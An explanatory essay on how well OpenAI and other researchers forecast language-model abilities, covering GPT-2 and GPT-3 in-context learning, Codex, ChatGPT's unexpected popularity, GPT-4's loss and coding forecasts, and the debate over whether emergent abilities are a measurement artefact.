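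Developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples or more, which changes the model's parameters. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared three alternatives that leave them unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100.

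OpenAI did not design the training procedure to produce this ability. The training program adjusts the model to predict the next token in any text. It doesn't mark passages as exercises or test whether the model can learn a new task from a few examples. Methods for training a system specifically to learn quickly already existed, but OpenAI used none of them.

### What OpenAI expected of GPT-2

Radford and colleagues nevertheless had a reason to think that text prediction might be enough. A translation exercise can be written as ordinary text: an instruction, an English sentence and its French version. Conventional training would minimise the loss on the French words only, while text prediction minimises it on every word, including the French ones. A model that predicted the whole passage as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible.

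This argument shows only that the ability could arise, because real training stops well short of the best possible prediction. In a simplified experiment, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with conventional training.

For ordinary web text, the GPT-2 researchers offered only what they called a speculation. People often demonstrate tasks in their writing, for instance by quoting a French phrase and then explaining it in English. The researchers suggested that a model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. They had made their training data as large and varied as they could to collect these demonstrations, so they probably had the idea before they saw the results.

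The results gave the speculation modest support. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for humans. GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers.

To get summaries, the team added "TL;DR:" after a news article. Internet users often put this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short summary. GPT-2's summaries averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue the average fell to 15.0, so the cue clearly changed what the model wrote. But the summaries were poor and sometimes got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

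GPT-2 scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues still called GPT-2's result "surprising to us", because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000 of the data.

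OpenAI's researchers correctly suspected that a model might learn tasks from plain text, but they did not expect GPT-2 to learn any French from so little French text. The GPT-2 paper presents the result cautiously, describing the model's performance without examples as "still far from use-able".

### The hypothesis behind GPT-3

Brown and colleagues also began with a low opinion of in-context learning, writing that it was far worse than fine-tuning and needed substantial improvement to be practical. But because loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, they thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve just as strongly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test this.

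The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model should show continued gains, and Alec Radford with first demonstrating that language models can learn from a few examples.

OpenAI published the prediction together with the result, so outsiders have only the company's word that the prediction came first. Its spending makes that claim more credible. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with tens for GPT-2, and a company would be unlikely to pay for that without expecting a considerable improvement. Still, "continued gains" predicts only the direction of change, so it would have been correct whether GPT-3 improved by five points or by fifty.

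The forecast was also risky. Another group of researchers had recently argued that larger models were bringing diminishing returns on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA with a few-shot prompt, up from a previous best of 68.0%.

### Results by model size

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They devised a set of arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 random problems, and counted only exactly correct answers. These are the percentages for adding two numbers below 100:

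| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

The four smallest models got almost nothing right, with or without examples, and the next two never got more than a fifth of the questions right. The 13-billion-parameter model could answer most of the questions, but usually only if the prompt included an example. It also did better with one example than with fifty, so more examples do not always help.

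The last step looks more abrupt than it might have with more models in between. Each of the other models is two or three times the size of the one before it, roughly, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of its nearest neighbour. (Researchers later disputed how sudden such jumps really are.)

With 50 examples, GPT-3 also got 94% of three-digit subtractions right, along with about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. To see whether it had memorised the answers, the team searched the training data for the three-digit test problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

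Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, because it suggests that larger models both knew more and made better use of the examples. The same pattern appears on a single test, LAMBADA, where a fill-in-the-blank prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10.

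On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up in 21 million documents, had scored 68.0%. GPT-3's French-to-English translation score rose from 21.2 BLEU with no examples to 39.2 with 64, far above GPT-2's 11.5. Part of the improvement over GPT-2 came from the training data, because OpenAI had stopped filtering out other languages and 7% of the words were not English.

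Examples also helped GPT-3 write fake news. When given only the opening of an article, it often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies, so the team put three real articles in the prompt first. About 80 people then tried to tell its short articles from human ones. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model. GPT-3's articles had reached the quality of text that OpenAI worried about in 2019, but the company had seen fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of that year, and no successful ones.

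### Where GPT-3 stayed weak

GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The team tried several phrasings of the question without success. GPT-3 also struggled to tell whether one sentence follows from another. On the hardest version of that test, the smaller models scored at chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system. On reading comprehension questions from high-school English exams, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90.0% for the best system.

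GPT-3 failed at some tasks that closely resembled ones it could do. With 100 examples in the prompt, it could recover 67% of words that had a stray character inserted between every two letters, but only 0.4% of words spelled backwards. Both tasks require breaking a word into its letters, and a person who can do the first can do the second.

Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 had trouble comparing sentences because it reads text in only one direction, whereas some other models can read in both. They proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, and did not report having expected that pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Better prompts might also have raised some of the scores. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how prompts with intermediate steps of reasoning can improve large models' answers.

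Although scaling had worked for GPT-3, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" predicted that scaling up text prediction alone would probably run into limits. It suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning or images, all of which developers went on to use.

### The programs GPT-3 wrote

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API, a service that let outside developers send prompts to GPT-3 from their own software. Users soon got it to write working code as well as prose. Later that year The New York Times published the feature *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020).

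GPT-3's programs were short and simple, but *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* (The New York Times, 2021) reported that they surprised even the researchers who had built the system. This is the reporter's summary rather than a quotation, but it agrees with Amodei's recollection that OpenAI discovered the Python ability during training. It also agrees with the software news site InfoQ (2021), which reported that OpenAI made the discovery in its own experiments.

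The API's users showed OpenAI more of what GPT-3 could do with code, such as making websites in JavaScript, but they probably did not discover its coding ability. The GPT-3 paper, which came out shortly before the API, lists code completion among the useful applications of language models. It reports results on dozens of tasks, but none of them tests programming. OpenAI seems to have known that language models could help programmers, but it does not seem to have planned for GPT-3 to write programs from a description.

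OpenAI then developed the ability deliberately. InfoQ reported that it created Codex by further training a GPT-3 model on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI said a later version could write in more than a dozen programming languages. When OpenAI and GitHub launched the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021, about a year after the API opened, it ran on Codex.

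OpenAI wrote a benchmark called HumanEval to measure Codex. Each problem describes in words what a short Python function should do, and an answer counts only if the program works. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. InfoQ reported that a version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems at least once when it made 100 attempts at each.

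GPT-3's score of zero on HumanEval is consistent with users having seen it write working programs. Users could choose easy requests, try again and keep the programs that worked, whereas HumanEval's problems were fixed. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that GPT-3 could not program at all.

The benchmark also included GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI with 6 billion parameters, which solved 11.4%. GPT-J was about one twenty-ninth the size of GPT-3, but its training data included 95 gigabytes from GitHub, as TechTalks' *OpenAI Codex shows the limits of large language models* (2021) pointed out. GPT-3's training data probably included some code too, because most of it came from web pages and the Times thought GPT-3 had learned from programs posted online, though TechTalks wrote that it contained none. A forecast based on size alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-3 above GPT-J.

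### Later explanations

Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training, and thought the answer might vary by task. It must have learned translation in training, since three word pairs are too few to learn French from. It seems more likely to learn the stray-character puzzles from the examples, because it solved only 8% of them without any. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) lists later work that offers two kinds of explanation. One is that patterns recur within passages of the training data, so a model learns to use earlier text to predict what comes next. The other is that the network, as it processes the examples, does something like the small corrections made in training, but without changing its parameters.

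The explanation based on training data could have supported a general forecast, and in 2019 Radford and colleagues made one on similar grounds. An explanation of what happens inside a trained network is less useful before the network exists. To predict GPT-3's results, OpenAI would also have needed to know how large a model must be to do a given task, which neither explanation provides by itself. Years later, researchers outside the company were still puzzled by abilities that models had not been trained for. "I don't know how they're doing it," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*.

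## ChatGPT: a launch whose popularity its makers did not expect

From 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and its successors mainly to software developers. On 30 November 2022 it released a closely related model as ChatGPT, a free chat window on a web page. A million people used it in the first five days. The highest reported guess from anyone at OpenAI before the launch was 100,000 users in the first week.

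### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. A team started building it in early 2022, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn's 2023 article for Fortune. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the first testers were less keen than the company had hoped, because they didn't know what to talk to a chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. It returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort, and Brockman admitted he had doubted it would work. He also told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (Nolan, *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*).

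Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, described the same months in Lenny's Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT* (2025). Volunteers had built prototypes of a meeting assistant and a coding tool, but whenever they tested one, people wanted to use it for everything else. The team lost patience and gave itself ten days to release something general. Turley said the plan was to launch before the holidays, collect data on how people used it and then shut it down. Until about the night before launch, the product was called "Chat with GPT-3.5".

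There were still doubts that night. On OpenAI's podcast (2025), Turley and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, discussed how Ilya Sutskever, its lead scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions. He found only about five of the answers acceptable, and the company had to decide whether to go ahead.

OpenAI called the launch a "low-key research preview". In a few posts announcing it, chief executive Sam Altman described an early demo with many limitations, though he also predicted that language interfaces were going to be "a big deal" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report a year later by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2023).

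### How many people came

The top bet in the pool, 100,000 users in a week, works out to about 14,000 a day, and the other guesses were presumably lower. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, which is 200,000 a day, or about 14 times as many. In January 2023 Altman told an audience of investors that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", or about a tenth, which is close to the top bet.

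Turley took four days to believe ChatGPT's usage numbers. On the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken, and on the second he thought the traffic came from a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. On the third he accepted that ChatGPT was going viral but was sure it would fade. According to the host of OpenAI's podcast, who worked at the company at the time, Altman was still telling staff at the Christmas party several weeks later that interest would die down.

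A larger figure, 100 million users within two months, is often quoted but is less reliable. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) attributed it to "some estimates", and Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* attributed it to Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. It is therefore an outside estimate of how many people visited a website, and it may count someone twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. OpenAI itself announced the figure of one million, which is enough to show that the bets were far too low, whatever the true number was in January.

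OpenAI's preparations also suggest that it expected a small audience. It ran out of chips and database connections, and some of its suppliers limited how many requests it could send. For the first weeks, visitors often found a page with a short machine-written poem saying that ChatGPT was down. A shortage of chips could have caused some of this even if OpenAI had foreseen the demand. But OpenAI could have fixed two of the problems without buying more chips. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that the login system was a major bottleneck, and that the public service was running inefficient code although the research side had faster versions.

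OpenAI had no plan for charging customers either. Turley said it introduced the paid subscription to turn away people who were less serious about using ChatGPT. He arrived at $20 a month by posting a four-question survey on the chat service Discord.

### What was new and what was not

ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models descended from GPT-3. OpenAI had already released another descendant of GPT-3, InstructGPT, in January 2022. OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people read several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.

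About three months after the launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said the team had used much the same method as for InstructGPT, with a few adjustments and some training on conversations, which turned out to help a great deal. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said raters also judged things specific to an assistant, such as whether it asked a follow-up question when a request was unclear.

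However, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks. Leike said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Schulman thought the difference was that ChatGPT was better at working out what people meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

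ChatGPT was also much easier for the public to use, because it needed only a free account and a web browser. Previously, using one of these models generally meant writing software, paying for access or finding a product another company had built. Turley considered the free access and simple interface very important. He thought anyone with access to GPT-3.5 could have built something similar, perhaps with a slightly worse model, and that it would have taken off. If he is right, outside developers missed the same opportunity for at least six months.

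### Capable and useful

A model's usefulness depends on both its capability and how much effort people must spend to get a good answer. GPT-3 could do many tasks if the user first wrote out several worked examples. ChatGPT's users could ask a question and then say what was wrong with the answer, so a model with similar test scores became useful to far more people.

OpenAI's staff understood ChatGPT's abilities and limits fairly well. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Fedus said in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and his colleague Christina Kim added that it tended to make things up. Both weaknesses were real and gave the team good reason to keep expectations low, but the staff overestimated how much such faults would put people off. Readers had been similarly forgiving of faults in GPT-2's fake news stories in 2019.

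Fedus told Heaven that he thought the odds were against ChatGPT because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed before. Shortly before the launch, Meta had quickly withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, because it produced false information.

Familiarity with better models probably added to the misjudgment. Brockman told Stratechery that his "prediction error" was failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5. Most of the public had never used anything like ChatGPT, but staff were already using GPT-4, which had finished training in August, and once they had a new model they saw only flaws in the old one. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else.

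OpenAI anticipated ChatGPT's harms better than its popularity. Schulman said the team's biggest worry before the launch was that the model invented facts, and it continued to do so afterwards. Agarwal said testers had got some unwanted answers from it, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 already produced. The team also knew that people would find ways around the model's refusals. But Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much users would probe ChatGPT's political views, and said OpenAI might have chosen its training data differently had it known.

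### How far to trust the accounts

Altman's posts are the best evidence of what OpenAI expected, because they date from launch day, but they do not forecast demand. The "research preview" label is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected few users than it first appears, because even a company hoping for a hit could sensibly use it as a precaution. Fedus said the team did not want to oversell ChatGPT as a big advance. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* adds that Altman pushed for the launch partly to beat competitors, which suggests he thought it mattered.

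The betting pool provides a number, but it is less well sourced. Hao and Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, and attributed the pool to one they did not name. They did not report how many people placed bets or whether the bettors knew much about ChatGPT. The figure is plausible mainly because Altman said on the record, ten months before their article appeared, that he had been wrong by about the same factor.

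The other accounts from named people are also recollections, some from within three months of the launch and some from years later. In all of them, ChatGPT's popularity was a surprise, but they differ on how low expectations had been. Schulman told Heaven that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become mainstream. He also said that testers had liked it, and Fedus said the private trial had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. Brockman remembered having to pay about 200 testers to use it, and thought that anyone not close to the details would have seen little sign of demand.

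The speakers may disagree partly because they had different groups of testers in mind, since OpenAI tried out several versions over several months. Their jobs may also have shaped their accounts, because Fedus and Schulman worked on the model while Brockman was looking at the whole company. Together, the accounts support the view that OpenAI expected a modest success, but not the claim that everybody there expected a flop.

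### Whether anyone could have forecast it

Nobody can reliably predict which products will go viral, and on one view this fully explains why ChatGPT's popularity surprised its makers. Film studios and toy makers often make the same mistake. Three months after the launch, with all the data available, Leike still said the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread as it did. The benchmark scores had barely moved, and a very similar model had been on sale for months without causing a craze. If this view is right, the episode is mainly about marketing and is weak evidence of how well developers understand their models.

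Turley accepted part of this in his interview with Lenny's Podcast. He said that no company knows whether people will like a product until it ships, but that it normally knows what the product can do. He thought an AI developer has to watch people use a model to learn that too. Kahn recounts that on the first day, users had ChatGPT debug code, write a cookie recipe and draft a script for *Seinfeld*, and a dermatologist tried medical questions on it. A company could not have listed all such requests beforehand, let alone tested them.

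Later figures also suggest that the standard benchmarks were a poor guide to what people would value. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a fairly small share. A multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a model gives good advice on a difficult letter. The fact that millions of people ask for such advice and come back for more is some evidence that the advice is good.

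Return visits matter more here than the number of users in the first week, because curiosity alone can bring people to a website for a few days. Turley had worried that people would find ChatGPT clever but have no reason to return. The team then saw that people were returning, though at first he didn't understand why. By August 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, but most of that growth came after OpenAI had replaced the original model and added features such as web search. Turley attributed about a third of the improvement in retention each to better models, new features and ordinary product work. The early return visits are therefore better evidence about the 2022 model than the later totals.

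OpenAI probably could not have predicted within a factor of ten how many people would use ChatGPT, so the objection is right on that point. It is less convincing about usefulness, because OpenAI had some evidence of that before the launch. Its testers had kept trying to use a meeting assistant and a coding tool for other things, a fairly clear sign that people wanted a general assistant. The team responded by releasing one, but planned to shut it down after the holidays.

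## GPT-4: what was predicted before training and what was found after

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-4, which the company released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, training data or computing power, but contains two numerical forecasts that OpenAI made before knowing the results.

### The loss forecast

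OpenAI had a practical reason to make forecasts. Engineers can tune the settings of a small model by training it many times, but they can't do that with a model as large as GPT-4. The company therefore developed training methods that behaved predictably at every size, and tested them by predicting GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

which is an ordinary scaling law with one addition. L is again the loss, C the computing power, and a and b constants from the fit (b is negative here). The added constant, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since even a perfect model can't always know which word comes next.

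The floor matters in a long extrapolation. Suppose the floor, c, is 1 and the rest of the loss halves with every 10,000-fold increase in computing power. If a tiny model has a loss of 3, a model with 10,000 times the computing power has a loss of 2, and the next 10,000-fold increase brings it to 1.5. An engineer who ignored the floor would see the loss fall by a third in the first step, expect the same in the second, and predict 1.33.

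OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve, though OpenAI showed this only in a graph and did not state the error.

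This was an impressive extrapolation, but of the quantity that is easiest to predict. As with GPT-3, outsiders have only OpenAI's own statement as evidence that it made the forecast before the result was known.

### The coding forecast

The second forecast was about HumanEval, the set of Python problems that OpenAI had written to test Codex. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It recorded the forecast before training ended, using only information it had before training began. The formula was

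−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The negative logarithm of the pass rate behaves much like a loss. It is 0 for a problem the model always solves and 2.30 for one it solves one time in ten.

The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because a very low pass rate is difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and said the other five forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

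In this case GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had predicted, and OpenAI did not say by how much or why. The shortfall may have been small in practice, because the logarithm can make a small difference in pass rate look large when failures are rare. If OpenAI had predicted a pass rate of 99% and GPT-4 had achieved 97%, the measured quantity would be about three times the forecast, but few users would notice the difference.

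An accurate forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate doesn't determine the ordinary score, which is the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 50%, while a model that solves both 30% of the time has an average of 30%. The average logarithm, with its sign reversed, is 1.20 for both. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score.

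The missing 15 problems are a more serious limitation. A developer who wants warning of new abilities cares most about tasks that small models can't do at all, and the method has nothing to extrapolate from on those tasks.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes. An anonymous entrant submitted one of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect.

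The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples. In one of them, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, so the bet costs him $818.55 on average. He loses, and the answer given is that he made the wrong decision. In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose.

In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet was still bad, with an average loss of $46.70, so the correct answer is no. A model that has learned from the examples to check only whether the person won will answer yes.

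Small models scored at about chance. In several model families, larger models scored below chance, probably because they could pick up the misleading pattern but not yet set it aside. GPT-4 did well, though anyone extending the falling curve would have predicted that it would do badly.

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google had seen the same reversal four months before GPT-4's release. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the original contest. As scale increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily on any of the four tasks where it had kept falling.

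GPT-4 had finished training by then, so this work could not have informed a forecast made before or during the run. OpenAI also did not publish a forecast for Hindsight Neglect, so the episode is evidence that a trend can mislead a forecaster, not that OpenAI made a wrong prediction. GPT-4 still failed at least one similar task. When McKenzie and colleagues asked it to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, it corrected the mistake. Most of the models later tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) got nearly every Hindsight Neglect question right.

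### How steady progress can look sudden

All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of GPT-3's sudden jump in three-digit addition, and the effect is stronger in longer tasks. For a task of 20 steps with independent mistakes, the chance of getting everything right is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
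| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a model's accuracy per step improves substantially, from 70% to 80%, it would probably score zero or one on a 100-question test both before and after. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 97%, raises the score by 42 points.

Researchers disagree about how many of the abrupt jumps in language models' abilities come from this kind of scoring. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic and MMLU, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

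One of them was the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed. OpenAI thought it might have failed because it read text in only one direction. PaLM also reads in only one direction, but its largest version beat chance on the test. Wei and colleagues pointed out that more scale was therefore enough to fix the failure.

### The argument that sudden abilities are a mirage

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how people scored the answers. They offered three kinds of evidence.

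"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first retested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right. With the strict scoring but many more test questions, even the small models turned out to be slightly better than chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other requires the model to give the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps they examined disappeared under the Brier score, which gives credit for putting some probability on the right answer. Finally, they made "emergent"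 abilities appear in small image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the paper that they were not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones seemed to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports only the narrower claim, because the team could not run several of the models with reported jumps, such as PaLM and Gopher.

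Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that strict scoring is often what people want. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use. He also showed that the loss itself had a sharp bend on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. And he doubted that any change of metric would make the curve for Hindsight Neglect, which falls and then rises sharply, look predictable.

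Wei and his co-authors had anticipated part of the objection. They reported in 2022 that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat. But they could not tell from the loss how large a model had to be before its scores would start to rise, and Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that anybody could predict strict scores from smooth ones. This is the stronger reply for a developer deciding what to prepare for, because smooth progress on another measure is little help if nobody can use it to predict the scores of interest.

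### Attempts to predict the scores

Some of the mirage paper's researchers later found one reason the translation is hard. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer through each stage of the scoring.

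Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while the rest goes to words that aren't among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the right option has doubled.

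On one benchmark of science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer closely followed computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. This share fell to 40% when the measure compared the right option with the wrong ones, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score, a smooth measure, did not restore it. Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended smooth measures in 2023 as probably better for forecasting, so this result significantly qualifies their own advice.

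Other researchers have had some success. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues could use small models to predict success on individual problems. They let a model keep trying a problem until it succeeded, which allowed them to measure even very low success rates. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how Meta forecast multiple-choice scores for its Llama 3 model in two stages. Meta used computing power to predict the model's loss on the right answers, then used a separate curve to convert that loss into a score. Wei had called the usefulness of a similar method an open question.

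The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arise at random points in training, and that they arise sharply even when researchers measure the probability of the correct token.

Even if a model learns thousands of small skills suddenly and at random times, their combined effect on the loss can be a smooth curve. But if chance partly determines when a model acquires an ability, even a developer with an ideal measure could predict only the probability that a particular run will produce it.

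### What OpenAI did not forecast

GPT-4's examination results drew much of the attention at its release, and the technical report contains no forecast of them. OpenAI gave the model mock versions of exams written for people. These are some of its scores:

| Examination | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 147 | 163 |
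| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| AMC 10, the same for younger pupils (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates on the bar exam, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. But its score on the writing exam did not improve, and it doubled GPT-3.5's score on the harder mathematics contest while doing slightly worse on the easier one. A single loss curve doesn't show this pattern. Post-training doesn't seem to explain it either, since the base model did as well on average as the post-trained model on the multiple-choice questions.

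OpenAI did not publish the scores it had expected, so none of this shows that the results surprised it. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, later said that seeing a model do well in biology or maths tests was different from predicting its performance statistically. "There's always some magic", she said of watching larger models gain abilities, in CCW Digital's *OpenAI's CTO Breaks Down the Top 3 Unexpected Outcomes of ChatGPT's Launch*. By her account, OpenAI had bet that new abilities would appear but was still surprised when they did.

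In mid-2022 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without specific training on its questions. He thought this would take two or three years, he recalled in an essay that appears in SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*. That September OpenAI showed him a model that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote what he considered outstanding answers to six open-ended ones, according to Zee News' *The Age of AI Has Begun*.

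Gates was far off, but he was not a developer. GPT-4 finished training that August, so OpenAI was probably already training it when he set the challenge. In OpenAI's later tests, even GPT-3.5 scored 4 out of 5 on AP Biology, which suggests Gates underestimated existing models as well as the speed of progress.

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 described a range of its abilities in a paper usually known as "Sparks of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with the breadth of human ability.) GPT-4 had, for instance, drawn a recognisable unicorn by writing graphics code and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The researchers thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Critics objected that outsiders could not repeat the tests, because Microsoft had used a version the public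 never received, and could not check whether the undisclosed training data contained similar examples. The paper reports abilities the researchers found by looking for them, and it includes no earlier forecast to compare them with.

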